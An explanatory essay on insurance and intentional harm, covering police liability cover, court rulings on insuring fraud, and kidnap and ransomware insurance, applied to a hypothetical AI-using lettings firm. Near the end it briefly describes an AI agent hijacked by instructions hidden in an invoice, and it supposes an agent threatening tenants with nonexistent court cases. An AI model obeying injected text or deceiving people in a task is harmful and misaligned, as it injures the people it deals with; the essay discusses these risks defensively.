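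Rappaport's interviews with people in the industry suggest that some insurers offer training, advise on rules for the use of force, and press troublesome departments to change how they supervise their officers. According to a second review in Jotwell, Schwartz thinks an outside insurer may do this better than a city that pays its own claims, because the insurer can require changes to department policies and staff as a condition of a low deductible or of coverage. A mayor who demanded the same changes would have to confront the police in public.

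Insurers occasionally carry out the threat to withdraw cover. In 2010 Maywood, a small city near Los Angeles, lost its cover after a long run of claims, disbanded its police department and handed policing to the county sheriff. The city could not run a police force without insurance, so the insurer's decision had the same effect as revoking a licence.

Police departments are an imperfect match for AI deployers. A shooting or a beating is usually known the same day, and often someone has filmed it, so the insurer quickly learns which department has a problem. Diverted deposits may stay hidden for months. But a deployer can change its agent's permissions in a minute, while a police chief who wants officers to use less force has to retrain all of them, and the retraining may not work. The comparison also covers only misuse by people under the insured's control. It has very little bearing on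 Larkfield's owner, whose nearest counterpart would be a mayor who ordered the beatings.

### How far to trust the interviews

No statistical test published since 2017 appears to show whether insurers cause the police forces they cover to harm fewer people. Such a test would be difficult to run. *Liability Insurance For Police May Benefit Citizens* (An) reports Rappaport's finding that many small departments receive no misconduct claims, so there is little to count. Big forces such as Chicago's have plenty of claims but don't have this kind of insurance.

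Before-and-after figures from insurers would not show whether their interventions work, because insurers tend to step in after a bad run, and bad runs often end by themselves. Suppose an insurer had given a day's training in 2014 to every American doctor with one paid claim in the previous five years. Even if the training had been worthless, the insurer could have reported that 88% of them had no claims in the next five years. To learn whether the training worked, it would have had to train a randomly chosen half of those doctors and compare them with the rest.

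What people say in interviews also depends on what they have reason to say. A police insurer has a commercial reason to describe its own training as effective. The directors' insurers who told Baker and Griffith that they did no monitoring had nothing to gain from saying so, which makes their statement more believable than any claim of success. Interviews can establish that an insurer inspected a department or cancelled its policy, and why, but not how many people would have been hurt otherwise.

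### What gives an insurer influence

Ownership by policyholders seems to help, but only to a limited extent. In a 1986 survey that Rolph describes, 87% of doctor-owned insurers had restricted what some doctors could do, about 40% had required further training, and slightly fewer had arranged supervision. Other malpractice insurers seldom used such measures. But the doctor-owned companies applied them to fewer than 1% of their policyholders, and hardly any made doctors pay part of a claim. The companies worried that this would set doctors against their insurers when the two had to defend a lawsuit together.

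Specialist knowledge isn't enough to make an insurer supervise the people it covers. Directors' underwriters know a lot about which companies are likely to be sued, but they use it only to set the price. The size of the policy matters too. The standard malpractice policy pays up to $1 million a claim, and a $4,000 premium won't pay for anyone to monitor an allergist's work. A city's policy, by contrast, covers a whole police force, and a law firm's covers hundreds of lawyers. But directors' policies can also be large, and their insurers still do little supervision.

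The insurer's power to withdraw cover distinguishes the cases better. A small city that loses its insurance may have to close its police department. Doctors have been able to find cover fairly easily since the 1970s, when states set up insurers of last resort and doctors founded their own, so an insurer's threat to drop a doctor is weaker. A company whose directors' insurer becomes intrusive can look for another. This interpretation is based on a handful of industries that differ in many other ways, and Maywood is a single dramatic case, but it matches what the theory predicts.

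On this reading, an ordinary commercial insurer would have little influence over Larkfield, which could change insurers or run its agent without cover. A mutual owned by lettings companies would have more. It would see thefts at all its members, so it might notice that the same trick with bank details had worked at three of them in a month, and its members would have a reason to want careless members expelled. Even then, expulsion would hurt Larkfield only if its landlords, its bank or the law required it to be insured.

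## Court rulings and contract terms: who pays for intentional harm

Police insurers often pay when an officer assaults someone on purpose, because the policyholder is the city and the city did not intend the assault. Nearly all policies exclude harm that the policyholder causes deliberately, and in some places the law forbids insurers to pay for it, but other people still often end up bearing the cost.

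### Two barriers to insuring one's own wrongdoing

American businesses usually buy a general liability policy, which covers injury and damage from an "occurrence". Ryan, Vance and Boley (2025), lawyers at a firm that acts for insurers, write in *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* that an occurrence is usually defined as an accident that causes harm "neither expected nor intended from the standpoint of the insured". If a mugger attacks a guest in a lobby the hotel left unguarded, the hotel's policy may pay because the hotel did not intend the harm, even though the mugger did.

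Courts disagree about what "expected" harm means. Some ask whether the insured foresaw the harm (a subjective test), while others ask whether the insured should have known that harm was substantially probable (an objective test). Professional liability policies, which mainly cover financial losses, exclude fraud and dishonesty rather than expected harm.

The second barrier is the law. Under *Section 533* (2023) of the California Insurance Code, which dates from 1935, an insurer is not liable for a loss that the insured caused by a "wilful act", but it must still pay if the insured was negligent. In *Century-National Ins. v. Garcia*, the California Supreme Court treated this section as an exclusion in every policy, whether or not the insurer wrote it in. The next section of the code also bans insurance against criminal fines and restitution, and against the penalties and restitution that public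 prosecutors win in civil cases over unfair competition or false advertising.

English judges reached a similar result, partly by interpreting the contract. Lord Atkin reasoned in a 1938 ruling that a fire insurer has never agreed to pay customers who burn down their own houses. The Court of Appeal quoted that ruling in *Churchill Insurance v Charlton* (2001). English courts also refuse, on public policy grounds, to let people profit from their own crimes.

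These barriers can hurt victims. In 2023 a federal court applied section 533 to a talent agency sued for intentionally interfering with someone else's contracts. Hasan, in *Alleged Willful Conduct Enough to Bar Coverage*, explains that the court found this claim uninsurable because it necessarily alleged a wilful act. The agency also lost cover for the other claims because they were too closely tied to the first, even though not all of them required intent.

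A victim's lawyer therefore has a reason to play down the defendant's intent. If 600 tenants accuse the owner of Larkfield Lettings of using its AI agent to defraud them, they may lose their claim on the insurer, which could be the only party able to pay. Their lawyer might argue instead that Larkfield supervised its agent badly. The tenants would then be more likely to get their money, but the owner might never face a finding of fraud.

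### Fraud that no court has finally proved

Insurance policies for company directors often exclude fraud only after a court has established it in a ruling that can no longer be appealed. The Supreme Court of Delaware considered the effect of this condition in *RSUI Indemnity Co. v. Murdock* (2021).

David Murdock ran the fruit company Dole and owned about 40% of it. In November 2013 he bought the rest for $13.50 a share. After a nine-day trial, a Delaware judge found that Murdock and Dole's president, Michael Carter, had committed fraud by driving down the share price and misleading the committee that negotiated for the other shareholders. The fraud had cut the price by 16.9%, or $2.74 a share, and the judge held the two men liable for $148 million. Murdock settled for the full amount and paid it. Shareholders who had sold before the buyout then sued in federal court, and Dole settled with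 them for $74 million.

Dole had bought its insurance in layers, and RSUI had agreed to pay up to $10 million after other insurers had paid $75 million. RSUI refused to pay, arguing that both settlements resulted from fraud. But the exclusion required a "final and non-appealable adjudication" against the insured "in the underlying action". The trial judge had found fraud in the first lawsuit, while the parties settled the second before any court ruled on it. The Delaware Supreme Court therefore held that the exclusion did not apply to the second settlement. That settlement alone was large enough to use up RSUI's limit, so the court did not have to decide whether the exclusion applied to the first. RSUI had to pay $10 million plus $2.3 million in interest.

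RSUI also argued that Delaware public policy should bar insurance for fraud. The court disagreed because a Delaware statute lets companies insure their directors "against any liability", including liability for which the company itself could not reimburse them. Dole's headquarters and directors were in California, so RSUI had wanted the court to apply California law, under which section 533 might have let it avoid paying. The court chose Delaware law mainly because Dole was a Delaware company. Whether insurers pay for directors' fraud may therefore depend on the state where the company is registered.

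Waiting for a final ruling makes sense because directors who face false accusations need money for lawyers long before a court clears them, and many cases settle before anything is proved. But the condition also gives a guilty director a strong reason to settle. Suppose Larkfield had such a policy, its owner collected $300,000 in invented cleaning charges, and a trial judge ordered the owner to pay the tenants $400,000. If the owner appealed and lost, the owner would owe the whole $400,000. If the owner instead settled for $400,000 during the appeal, the insurer could have to pay all but the $25,000 deductible, and the owner would keep $275,000 of the invented charges. Insurers limit this danger by requiring customers to get their consent before settling.

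Murdock had bought the shares through a holding company that the policy did not insure, and RSUI also argued that it could reduce its payment by that company's share of the blame. The court disagreed and applied the "larger settlement rule", under which the insurer pays the whole settlement unless the uninsured party's conduct made it bigger. An insurer may therefore have to pay for wrongdoing by parties it does not insure.

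One reason the judges gave for allowing this kind of insurance was that it compensates innocent victims. In this case, though, Murdock had already paid the shareholders in the first lawsuit, and Dole and one of its insurers had paid those in the second, so RSUI's $10 million reimbursed the defendants. The ruling may help shareholders in cases where directors could not pay without insurance.

### A partner who did not ask

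English law firms must carry insurance that protects people who are liable for a fraud they took no part in. Under the minimum terms, which Clyde & Co's *Professional indemnity insurance and the issue of condoning fraud or dishonesty* (2023) quotes, the insurer may exclude a person's liability for dishonesty only if it was "committed or condoned by that person". The firm's innocent partners therefore remain covered, and clients can recover from the insurance by claiming against them.

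Stephen Jones, a partner in the Jirehouse group of firms, was handling the purchase of Taymouth Castle in Scotland for an American developer, Discovery Land. He misused $14 million of the client's money in 2018 and, in early 2019, another £5 million from a loan he had dishonestly raised against the castle. According to Legal Futures' *CA upholds ruling that solicitor did not condone partner’s £16m fraud*, the insurer, Axis, had to pay up to £3 million a claim, less an excess of £250,000, unless it could show that the other partner, Prentice, had condoned the fraud.

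Axis argued that Prentice had worked beside Jones for years and turned a blind eye. The judge agreed that Prentice had long known of problems at the firm and had sometimes been ready to behave dishonestly, but Prentice did not necessarily know that the problems involved clients' money. Simmons & Simmons' *Exclusions and aggregation in a solicitors’ PI policy* explains that this was not enough to show that Prentice had approved the thefts. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision. Clyde & Co expect the case to matter widely because many other policies use almost the same wording.

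The result is good for clients, who could hardly have known which partner was honest, but it does less for deterrence. A partner who discovers a theft must report it or risk losing cover by condoning it, while a partner who never looks at the accounts avoids that choice. The professional regulator can punish a partner for failing to look, but the insurance exclusion does not apply to that failure.

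Employers are in a similar position. If Larkfield's bookkeeper has the agent send deposits to a private account, the theft is the bookkeeper's wilful act, and Larkfield has at most been negligent. Section 533 expressly preserves cover for negligence by the insured. The insurer would pay the tenants on Larkfield's behalf and could try to recover the money from the bookkeeper. But ordinary commercial policies do not have to follow the solicitors' terms, and some exclude a claim if any insured person acted dishonestly, so Larkfield would need to check whether its policy counts employees as insured people.

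### Drivers who meant to hit someone

Compulsory motor insurance goes further, because it can pay the victim of a policyholder's deliberate crime. In the Court of Appeal case *Hardy v. Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), a security officer was checking a van when the driver drove off, dragging him along. The driver was uninsured, so the officer claimed from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which British motor insurers fund to compensate the victims of uninsured drivers. The bureau argued that it owed nothing because no insurance could have covered a deliberate crime, but the court ruled that it had to pay.

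The court ruled for the officer. Lord Denning held that compulsory motor insurance has to cover any use of the vehicle, "be it a murderous use or a playful use". A driver who deliberately injures someone cannot claim on the policy, but the victim can claim from the insurer if the driver doesn't pay. The bureau, which stands in for a missing insurer, therefore had to pay.

Twenty years later, the bureau took the question to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in *Gardner v Moore* (1984), and lost again. An uninsured driver had deliberately driven at a man on the pavement and seriously injured him. Lord Hailsham accepted that nobody should gain from their own wrongdoing, but held that this rule did not bar a victim who was not claiming through the wrongdoer.

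That last condition mattered in *Churchill Insurance v Charlton*. In October 1995 Sheridan Fisher deliberately reversed into a parked car in a Bournemouth hotel car park, injuring Jean Charlton in the back seat. Fisher was insured, but the car park was not legally a road, so the compulsory insurance rules did not apply. Charlton could claim from the insurer only by taking over Fisher's own rights under the policy, and Fisher had none because the collision was a deliberate crime. The insurer did not have to pay. Two of the three judges thought the collision could still be an "accident" under the policy, but her claim still failed.

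If Fisher had hit the car on the street outside, the insurer or the bureau would have paid Charlton. Lord Justice Laws explained the difference as a conflict between the public policy against people relying on their own wrongs and the public policy of protecting innocent people from dangerous drivers. Parliament had given victims priority only on roads.

Larkfield's tenants are in the same position as Charlton. No general law requires a company to insure its AI agent, so if Larkfield's owner defrauded the tenants and the company went bankrupt, they could only take over the company's rights against its insurer. The exclusion for intentional harm would defeat their claim. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund for victims of AI misuse could give them rights of their own.

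Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a motor insurer may recover from its customer whatever it paid beyond what it owed under the policy. For a deliberate attack, that is the full amount, so in principle the driver still bears the cost, although many drivers will not have the money.

### A profession that pays for stolen money

English solicitors also pay for one another's thefts through a compensation fund run by their regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The fund is for clients whose money a solicitor has stolen or failed to account for. It can pay up to £2 million where the firm had no insurance or its insurance does not cover the loss. Grants are at the SRA's discretion.

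The regulator shut down the law firm Axiom Ince in October 2023. The Serious Fraud Office alleges improper use of more than £60 million of clients' money, according to its *Five charged by SFO over collapse of law firm Axiom Ince*. The firm's owner and chief executive, Pragnesh Modhwadia, and four other former executives deny fraud. Their jury trial is set for February 2027, according to Legal Futures' *‘Axiom Ince Five’ set to face trial in February 2027*, so it is not yet established who, if anyone, stole the money.

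The fund began paying Axiom Ince's clients before the trial. By October 2025 it had paid them £37.5 million, and the SRA expects the total to reach about £39.1 million, or just under £200 for each of the roughly 200,000 solicitors it regulates. The money comes from a yearly levy. Individual solicitors have paid half of it, and firms that hold clients' money have paid the other half.

| Year | Levy on each solicitor | Levy on each firm |
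|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | £32 | £548 |
| 2023–24 | £30 | £660 |
| 2024–25 | £90 | £2,220 |
| 2025–26 | £70 | £1,950 |
| 2026–27 (proposed) | £170 | £2,170 |

The levy for 2024–25 was the first that the regulator set after Axiom Ince closed. Legal Futures' *Profession to pay out £39m to Axiom Ince clients* attributes the steep rise proposed for 2026–27 to the collapse of another firm, PM Law, in February 2026 and to the regulator's decision that individual solicitors should pay 70% of the total instead of half. The Law Gazette reports that the fund plans to raise more than £46 million, up from £26 million the year before. Legal Futures' *Revealed* puts the cost of PM Law at £30 million.

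A firm with excellent controls pays the same levy as a firm with poor ones, much as every owner of a Michigan fuel tank once paid the same price for cover. The levy therefore gives no firm a financial reason to guard against theft. The regulator has a stronger power than a premium because it can shut a firm down, and it intervened in 42 firms in the year to October 2025. It also pursues solicitors for the compensation paid to their clients. That year the fund recovered £4.5 million from solicitors and paid out £46.4 million in new grants. The two figures concern different cases, since recoveries often take years, but the gap suggests that honest solicitors bear most of the cost.

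Who pays for the losses at Axiom Ince may still change. Its insurer, Travelers, has paid £3 million, and the Law Gazette reports that the regulator means to claim £37.2 million from it. One reason for the claim may be that Modhwadia was the sole owner but only one of 16 directors, and an insurer cannot refuse cover just because some directors were dishonest. The insurers have sued the regulator in the firm's name. They allege that its investigator visited in 2022 but did not check the stated balances against bank statements, and that after the regulator suspended three people in August 2023, it let the firm go on handling clients' money. The balance fell from £23.5 million in late July to £2.2 million in October.

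If the regulator wins, the cost will pass from solicitors to an insurer, which will recover part of it from them through higher premiums. If the insurers win, the regulator will have to find the money for the damages, perhaps from the fees it charges the profession. Either way, the alleged thieves would pay only what somebody could recover from them.

### New York and insurance for gun owners

Regulators can also stop a policy before any court rules on it. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun owners' group, launched Carry Guard insurance in 2017 to cover the costs of shooting someone in self-defence. One gun control group called it "murder insurance". New York regulators objected that the programme gave gun owners liability cover if prosecutors charged them with a crime involving their guns, according to Claims Journal's *N.Y. Regulators Say NRA-Branded Liability Insurance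 Program Is Unlawful* (2018). The state's Department of Financial Services also found that some of the policy limits broke state law, according to Carrier Management (2018).

In May 2018 the department fined Lockton, the broker that ran the programme, $7 million. PropertyCasualty360 (2018) reports a separate $1.3 million fine for the Chubb subsidiary that underwrote it, and an order by Lloyd's of London that its members stop offering any insurance the NRA endorsed. In 2020 the NRA agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop marketing insurance in New York for five years, according to Claims Journal's *NRA Pays $2.5M After NY Probe into ‘Dangerous’ Insurance* (2020). That settlement also covered the department's accusation that the NRA had sold insurance without a licence. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the NRA to pursue a claim that the head of the department had pressured insurers to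 drop it because of its politics, which is a separate question from whether the policies were legal.

Carry Guard, an insurance policy for gun owners, is a hard case because people who shoot in self-defence mean to injure the attacker but may have done nothing unlawful, and nobody can be sure until the prosecution ends. Delaware's judges let directors accused of fraud keep their cover until their case is decided, while New York's regulator would not let insurers offer gun owners similar cover. This may be partly because money lost to fraud can be repaid, while a shooting cannot be undone.

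The policies were sold in New York only from April to November 2017, according to NRA Watch's *NRA Carry Guard Investigation*, a campaign group's summary of the settlement. Nobody appears to have measured whether they made anyone more willing to shoot. A regulator could take the same action against a policy that paid the legal costs of deployers charged with using AI agents for fraud, and would have the same difficulty with deployers who turned out to be innocent.

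### Arguments for and against paying

In *Hardy*, Lord Justice Diplock proposed a test similar to one an economist would use. A court should weigh the seriousness of the act, and how much paying the claim would encourage such acts, against the harm to society of not paying.

The main argument for having insurers pay for intentional harm is that victims need the money. Someone run over on purpose is just as injured as someone run over by accident. The wrongdoer can still go to prison even if an insurer pays. Delaware's judges added in an earlier case that an insured wrongdoer may also face higher premiums or lose cover.

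The judge they overruled in that earlier case, which concerned punitive damages, had taken the opposite view. Courts award punitive damages to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim, and the judge thought the punishment would lose its purpose if wrongdoers could pass the cost to an insurer, and ultimately to the public. This objection is strongest for fraud, which people commit after comparing gains and losses. A driver about to run someone over is unlikely to be encouraged by knowing that an insurer will pay the victim.

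The effect on deterrence depends largely on whether the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from the wrongdoer, or pays what the wrongdoer owes. Under *Hardy* the driver still owes everything, so the driver's incentive to avoid causing harm barely changes. It may even grow stronger, because an insurer can pursue claims that are too small for individual victims. If Larkfield's owner took $500 from each of 600 tenants, few would hire a lawyer to get it back, but an insurer that had compensated them all would have a single $300,000 claim against the owner. Under the Delaware ruling, by contrast, the insurer paid money that the defendants would otherwise have paid themselves.

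If the wrongdoer has no money, the insurer will recover nothing, but refusing to pay the victims would not have deterred such a person either.

### Whose intention counts when an AI agent does the harm

Standard policy wording excludes harm the insured expected or intended, and section 533 bars coverage for the insured's own wilful acts. Those rules are settled, as is the rule that a court will hold the deployer, not the software, responsible for what an agent does. How judges will combine these rules in a dispute over an AI agent is still a matter of opinion, and most of the opinions come from lawyers whose clients have an interest in the answer.

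If an owner who controls Larkfield tells the agent to invent cleaning charges, that owner has almost certainly committed the wilful act on the company's behalf, because a company can form an intention only through the people who run it. Sending the demands by software rather than by post makes no difference. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They regard the exclusion of intentional acts as a long-standing limit on insurance that AI has not changed. Their example is "AI-washing", in which a company makes false claims about its use of AI.

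An innocent co-owner might keep cover, as Prentice did, but only if the policy treats each insured person separately. Policy wording that does this would also matter when the bookkeeper misuses the agent.

When a customer or an outsider deliberately uses Larkfield's AI system to cause harm, Larkfield itself may not have expected that harm. SDV Law, a firm that represents policyholders, argues in *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* that Larkfield's standpoint should count. It compares such claims with those against businesses that failed to supervise an employee or provide adequate security, where courts often separate a third party's intent from the insured's negligence. Insurers may reply that the injury resulted from someone's intentional conduct and was therefore no accident. SDV Law accepts that courts have yet to settle the question for AI, and that some insurers now avoid it by excluding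 generative AI altogether.

Coverage is less clear when no person intended the harm but the agent appears to have chosen it. For example, an agent told to collect more overdue rent might threaten tenants with court cases that don't exist. An insurer might call the threats deliberate, but under the usual wording the agent's apparent aims should not matter, because it is not an insured person. Treating the agent like an employee would not help the insurer much, since employers can be covered for wrongs that their staff commit deliberately. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

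Larkfield's own expectations could still defeat its claim. Ryan and colleagues think that most harm from well-known chatbots would count as accidental, because their makers train them with extensive safeguards. They are less sure about apps that other companies build on the same models for children, patients or other vulnerable people, especially if the design prioritizes engagement. A court using the objective test might decide that the company should have expected some users to be harmed. Proving this would require design details, which companies tend to keep secret.

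In the case of the mistaken eviction notices, coverage can depend on the choice of test. On the first day, the 200 notices are an accident under either test. If the agent has logged a warning but the owner hasn't opened it, a second batch the next day is still unexpected under the subjective test, and the insurer would probably have to pay. Under the objective test, the insurer could argue that any competent owner would have read the warning, so only this test gives the owner a reason to read the log.

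## Ransom cases: insurance against crimes by outsiders

An outsider who takes over a company's AI agent is not the insurer's customer, so premiums and exclusions cannot deter the attack directly. The victim's insurance may still influence the outsider, who might pick an insured target or demand more money. The best evidence comes from kidnapping and from ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's data until the company pays a ransom.

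Ransom insurance covers the policyholder's own loss, whereas liability insurance pays other people whom the policyholder has harmed. If attackers lock Larkfield's records, ransom cover may reimburse the ransom Larkfield pays. If they divert the tenants' rent, any insurance payment to the tenants would have to come from Larkfield's liability policy. Many cyber policies include both kinds of cover.

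### How kidnap insurers hold ransoms down

A generous ransom encourages more kidnapping, but a family trying to free a relative has little reason to care about that. An insurer with many customers does, provided that its competitors don't overpay either. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (Shortland, 2017) describes how insurers at Lloyd's of London, which underwrite or reinsure all kidnap insurance, handle the problem. About 20 syndicates compete for customers, but all must follow the same procedure for resolving a kidnap. They also share information about past cases and can shut out members who mislead the others or leak it.

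The insurer provides an adviser to guide the negotiation, and Shortland's *Held to ransom* (2019) explains the method. Companies don't tell employees that they are insured, so a hostage cannot reveal it. A relative or a struggling subsidiary negotiates, because kidnappers expect less money from them than from a multinational. Nobody raises an offer in response to a threat, since that would invite more threats. The kidnappers eventually find that holding the hostage costs them more than they can hope to gain by waiting.

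Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) quotes one of Shortland's cases, in which kidnappers in Mexico demanded $1 million for a company owner. The adviser knew that earlier cases in the area had settled for around $100,000. The hostage's brother offered $40,000 and raised it in smaller and smaller steps. After 16 days the kidnappers accepted $99,814.

Low settlements suggest that the discipline works, but they don't show what kidnappers would have demanded if nobody had insurance. Part of the success may come from paying potential kidnappers in advance. Insurers put customers in touch with security consultants who know which local strongman or militia can protect them, and some of the advice amounts to arranging discreet protection payments. Kidnapping can therefore fall without armed groups receiving less money.

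Shortland also points to terrorist kidnappings, where the law bars insurers from helping to pay and nervous officials have negotiated ransoms in the millions. The comparison is suggestive but inexact, because terrorists often want prisoners released or policies changed as well as money.

### What happened when countries banned kidnap insurance

Italy, Colombia and Venezuela have all banned kidnap insurance at some point. *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds* (Siegelman and Parchomovsky, 2020), the draft of an article published in 2022, reviews what happened after these bans. Italy had roughly 650 reported kidnappings between 1969 and 1991, or about 30 a year. After a strict law in 1991, it had 38 in seven years, or about 5.5 a year.

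There are several reasons to doubt that the insurance ban caused this striking fall. The Italian law also froze the assets of victims' families and stopped them from negotiating privately. Families who wanted to pay in secret had a new reason not to call the police, so reported kidnappings could fall faster than real ones. Countries also tend to pass such laws when kidnapping is unusually common, and it would often have declined anyway. The starting figure is uncertain too, since another count that Siegelman and Parchomovsky cite gives only 592 cases from 1960 to 2000.

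Abductions in Colombia fell 23%, from 1,717 in 1991 to 1,320 in 1992, before the country banned kidnap insurance in 1993. A peace group reported that Colombian guerrillas sometimes looked up captives on a laptop to see whether they had cover. That would make insured people more attractive hostages, but Siegelman and Parchomovsky note that this might only shift kidnappings from uninsured people to insured ones.

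Insurance could also save lives while increasing kidnappings, because insured families can meet the demands of the kidnappers most willing to kill. Siegelman and Parchomovsky call the evidence that insurance increases kidnapping "quite weak", though they think the effect is likely.

### What insured ransomware victims pay

The ransomware evidence is better because it compares insured and uninsured victims. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, combined attacks reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and 2022 with cases from a company that helps victims recover. Among the victims whose insurance status they knew, the difference was large:

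| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 75 | 307 |
| Share that paid a ransom | 44% | 24% |
| Average ransom among those that paid | €708,105 | €133,016 |

Insured companies might be bigger or have worse problems, so Meurs and colleagues analyzed 382 attacks and adjusted for revenue, backups, whether the attackers had stolen data, the year and the source of the case. After these adjustments, insured victims were no more likely to pay than uninsured ones, but those that paid still paid 2.7 to 2.8 times as much as uninsured victims that paid. The data include few payments, so the true multiple could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.

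Attackers may ask for more when they know that the victim is insured. TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance*, reporting on Meurs's doctoral research, says that attackers look for insurance documents as one of their first steps inside a network. Victims may also bargain less hard when the insurer is paying. Meurs and colleagues suggest this explanation but point out that, if it were right, insured victims should also have been more likely to pay.

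A third possibility is that companies with the most to lose buy the most insurance. Revenue is a crude measure of what a company stands to lose, since a small clinic may hold far more sensitive records than a large builder. Insurance status was also unknown for a few victims who paid about a third of all the ransom money. Since the study includes only victims, it cannot show whether criminals attack insured companies more often.

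### Why the terms of the policy matter

An insurer can pay for a ransom, or it can pay for the damage that follows when the victim refuses. Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, shows in a theoretical model that these have opposite effects. The most that a company with enough cash would agree to pay is

cost of refusing + cover for the ransom − cover for refusing.

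Suppose attackers lock Larkfield's records, and refusing to pay would cost it $300,000 in rebuilding and lost business. Without insurance, Larkfield would pay a ransom of up to $300,000. If a policy covers $200,000 of the rebuilding but none of the ransom, refusing costs Larkfield $100,000, so it would pay no more than that. If the policy instead covers $200,000 of the ransom and none of the rebuilding, Larkfield would agree to a ransom of up to $500,000, because its own share would be at most $300,000.

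Perdikakis finds that when attackers can read the policy, insurers do best to cover the full cost of refusing to pay. Ransoms then fall to whatever the attackers could earn by selling the stolen data. When attackers cannot read the policy, they have to guess what it covers, so a policy that reduces the cost of refusing does less to lower their demands. If companies are also short of cash, insurance can raise ransoms and leave the companies worse off, because it gives them money that attackers can demand. A legal cap on ransom cover could restore the benefit of insurance.

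Perdikakis assumes that insured and uninsured companies face the same risk of attack and ignores any effect of insurance on their precautions, so the model covers the size of ransoms but not the number of attacks. The Dutch figures are consistent with a market in which policies paid ransoms too readily, but they do not include the terms of each policy.

The model also helps explain why kidnap insurers hide their policies. An insurer can cover a company's cost of rebuilding its records, but it cannot make a family indifferent to a relative's death. Kidnap insurers cannot lower ransoms by making it easier to refuse payment, so they rely on secrecy and patience.

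### Whether cyber insurers made their customers safer

According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a huge and unexpected rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. In the Dutch cases, total ransoms rose from about €312,000 in 2019 to €27.6 million in 2020, although the number of attacks rose only from 84 to 113.

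Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, think insurers did little to reduce their customers' risk, partly because data was scarce. Most companies had no legal duty to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and many kept quiet to protect their reputation. Attackers also changed their methods, so even good records went out of date.

At the time, insurers had trouble judging how secure individual customers were. They relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a company had set up its safeguards. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, while leaving an old account without it. Brokers and customers resisted closer inspection, and an insurer that insisted on it could lose business. Most insurers therefore set premiums mainly by revenue or industry, so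 customers saved little by improving their security.

Insurers also could not easily learn which safeguards worked. After an attack, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation, and the lawyer may not want the findings written down in case the victims use them in court. If thieves stole rent because Larkfield never checked changes of bank details, the insurer's records might show the size of the claim but not the missing check. Leaving out such findings makes the current claim cheaper to defend but future claims harder to prevent.

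Finally, one attack on a widely used cloud service or operating system could hit many policyholders at once. Insurers have responded by limiting the cyber risk they take on and keeping deductibles high. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers in such markets will tend to help customers limit their liability without making harm less likely.

Shortland partly agrees. In King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026), Shortland says that cyber insurers paid small ransoms without question to get businesses running again, and that the ransoms kept growing. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a paper from the London security think tank RUSI that Shortland wrote with two of its researchers, found that cyber insurers had not agreed on how to negotiate or on minimum security standards. Competition had discouraged both. Kidnap insurers once had similar trouble but developed rules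 that stopped firms from undercutting one another.

### The case for required safeguards

The main reply is that insurers became stricter once they had lost enough money. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues that insurers' nervousness about cyber risk helped make safeguards such as multi-factor login standard. According to the RUSI paper, higher premiums and scarcer cover were probably also making some companies more careful. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers now require multi-factor login, encryption and firewalls, but dispute whether insurers have good evidence about which of these work best.

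Riedenstein gives no figures, and it is hard to say how much of the change insurers caused. Software companies and governments were promoting multi-factor login at the same time, and ransomware gave every company a reason to adopt it. A convincing test would compare similar companies whose insurers introduced the requirement at different times, as Boomhower did with Texas drillers.

There is better evidence that working backups reduce ransom payments, whoever requires them. In the Dutch cases, 11% of victims with fully recoverable backups paid a ransom, compared with 27% of those with no backups and 58% of those whose backups failed. After the same adjustments as before, working backups cut the odds of paying by a factor of about 27. It would therefore be useful for an insurer to require companies to test their backups. Meurs and colleagues' estimate for insurance would not include some of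 this benefit, because it compares companies with equally good backups.

Backups do not stop attackers from publishing stolen data. The 13 victims that paid despite having full backups paid an average of €1.5 million, the highest average when victims are grouped by backup status. Across the study, data theft was associated with ransoms about 4.4 times as large.

Some of the remedy also lies outside insurance. The University of Twente reports from Meurs's thesis that nearly half of ransomware groups stopped operating after police actions such as arrests, sanctions and the seizure of their websites. However, their members may start new groups.

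MacColl et al., in *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, oppose a ban on insuring ransoms and argue instead for stricter discipline across the whole market. Meurs and colleagues add that a ban might achieve little if the insurer's payment for other losses left the company with enough cash to pay the ransom.

### What carries over to a hijacked AI agent

An attacker who controls Larkfield's agent, which reads tenancy records and email, can use it to find the company's insurance policy in seconds. Larkfield should keep the policy where the agent can't access it, as companies keep kidnap insurance secret from their staff. This matters most if the policy pays ransoms.

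The kidnap insurers' slow bargaining carries over less well. Guarding a hostage costs money every day, so delay puts pressure on the kidnappers. Stolen data costs almost nothing to store, while a lettings company with locked records loses business every day. But Larkfield can end some threats at once. If an attacker threatens to have the agent send eviction notices to every tenant, Larkfield can cut off the agent's access to email, as long as it still controls the account.

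Multi-factor login would protect Larkfield against someone who had stolen a manager's password, but not against an attacker who hides instructions in a contractor's invoice, because the agent reads invoices as part of its job and the attacker doesn't need to log in. An insurer that copied the standard cyber requirements would miss this route. Limiting what the agent may do, and requiring a phone call before it changes bank details, would protect against both attacks.

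Some of the problems that Schwarcz and Wolff describe are worse with AI agents, while others may be easier to solve. Insurers have even less data on hijacked agents than they had on early ransomware, and attackers will keep changing their methods. But an insurer can test a copy of an agent and read its log, which should reveal more than a questionnaire. This helps only if customers accept the inspection and lawyers allow the insurer to keep the findings.

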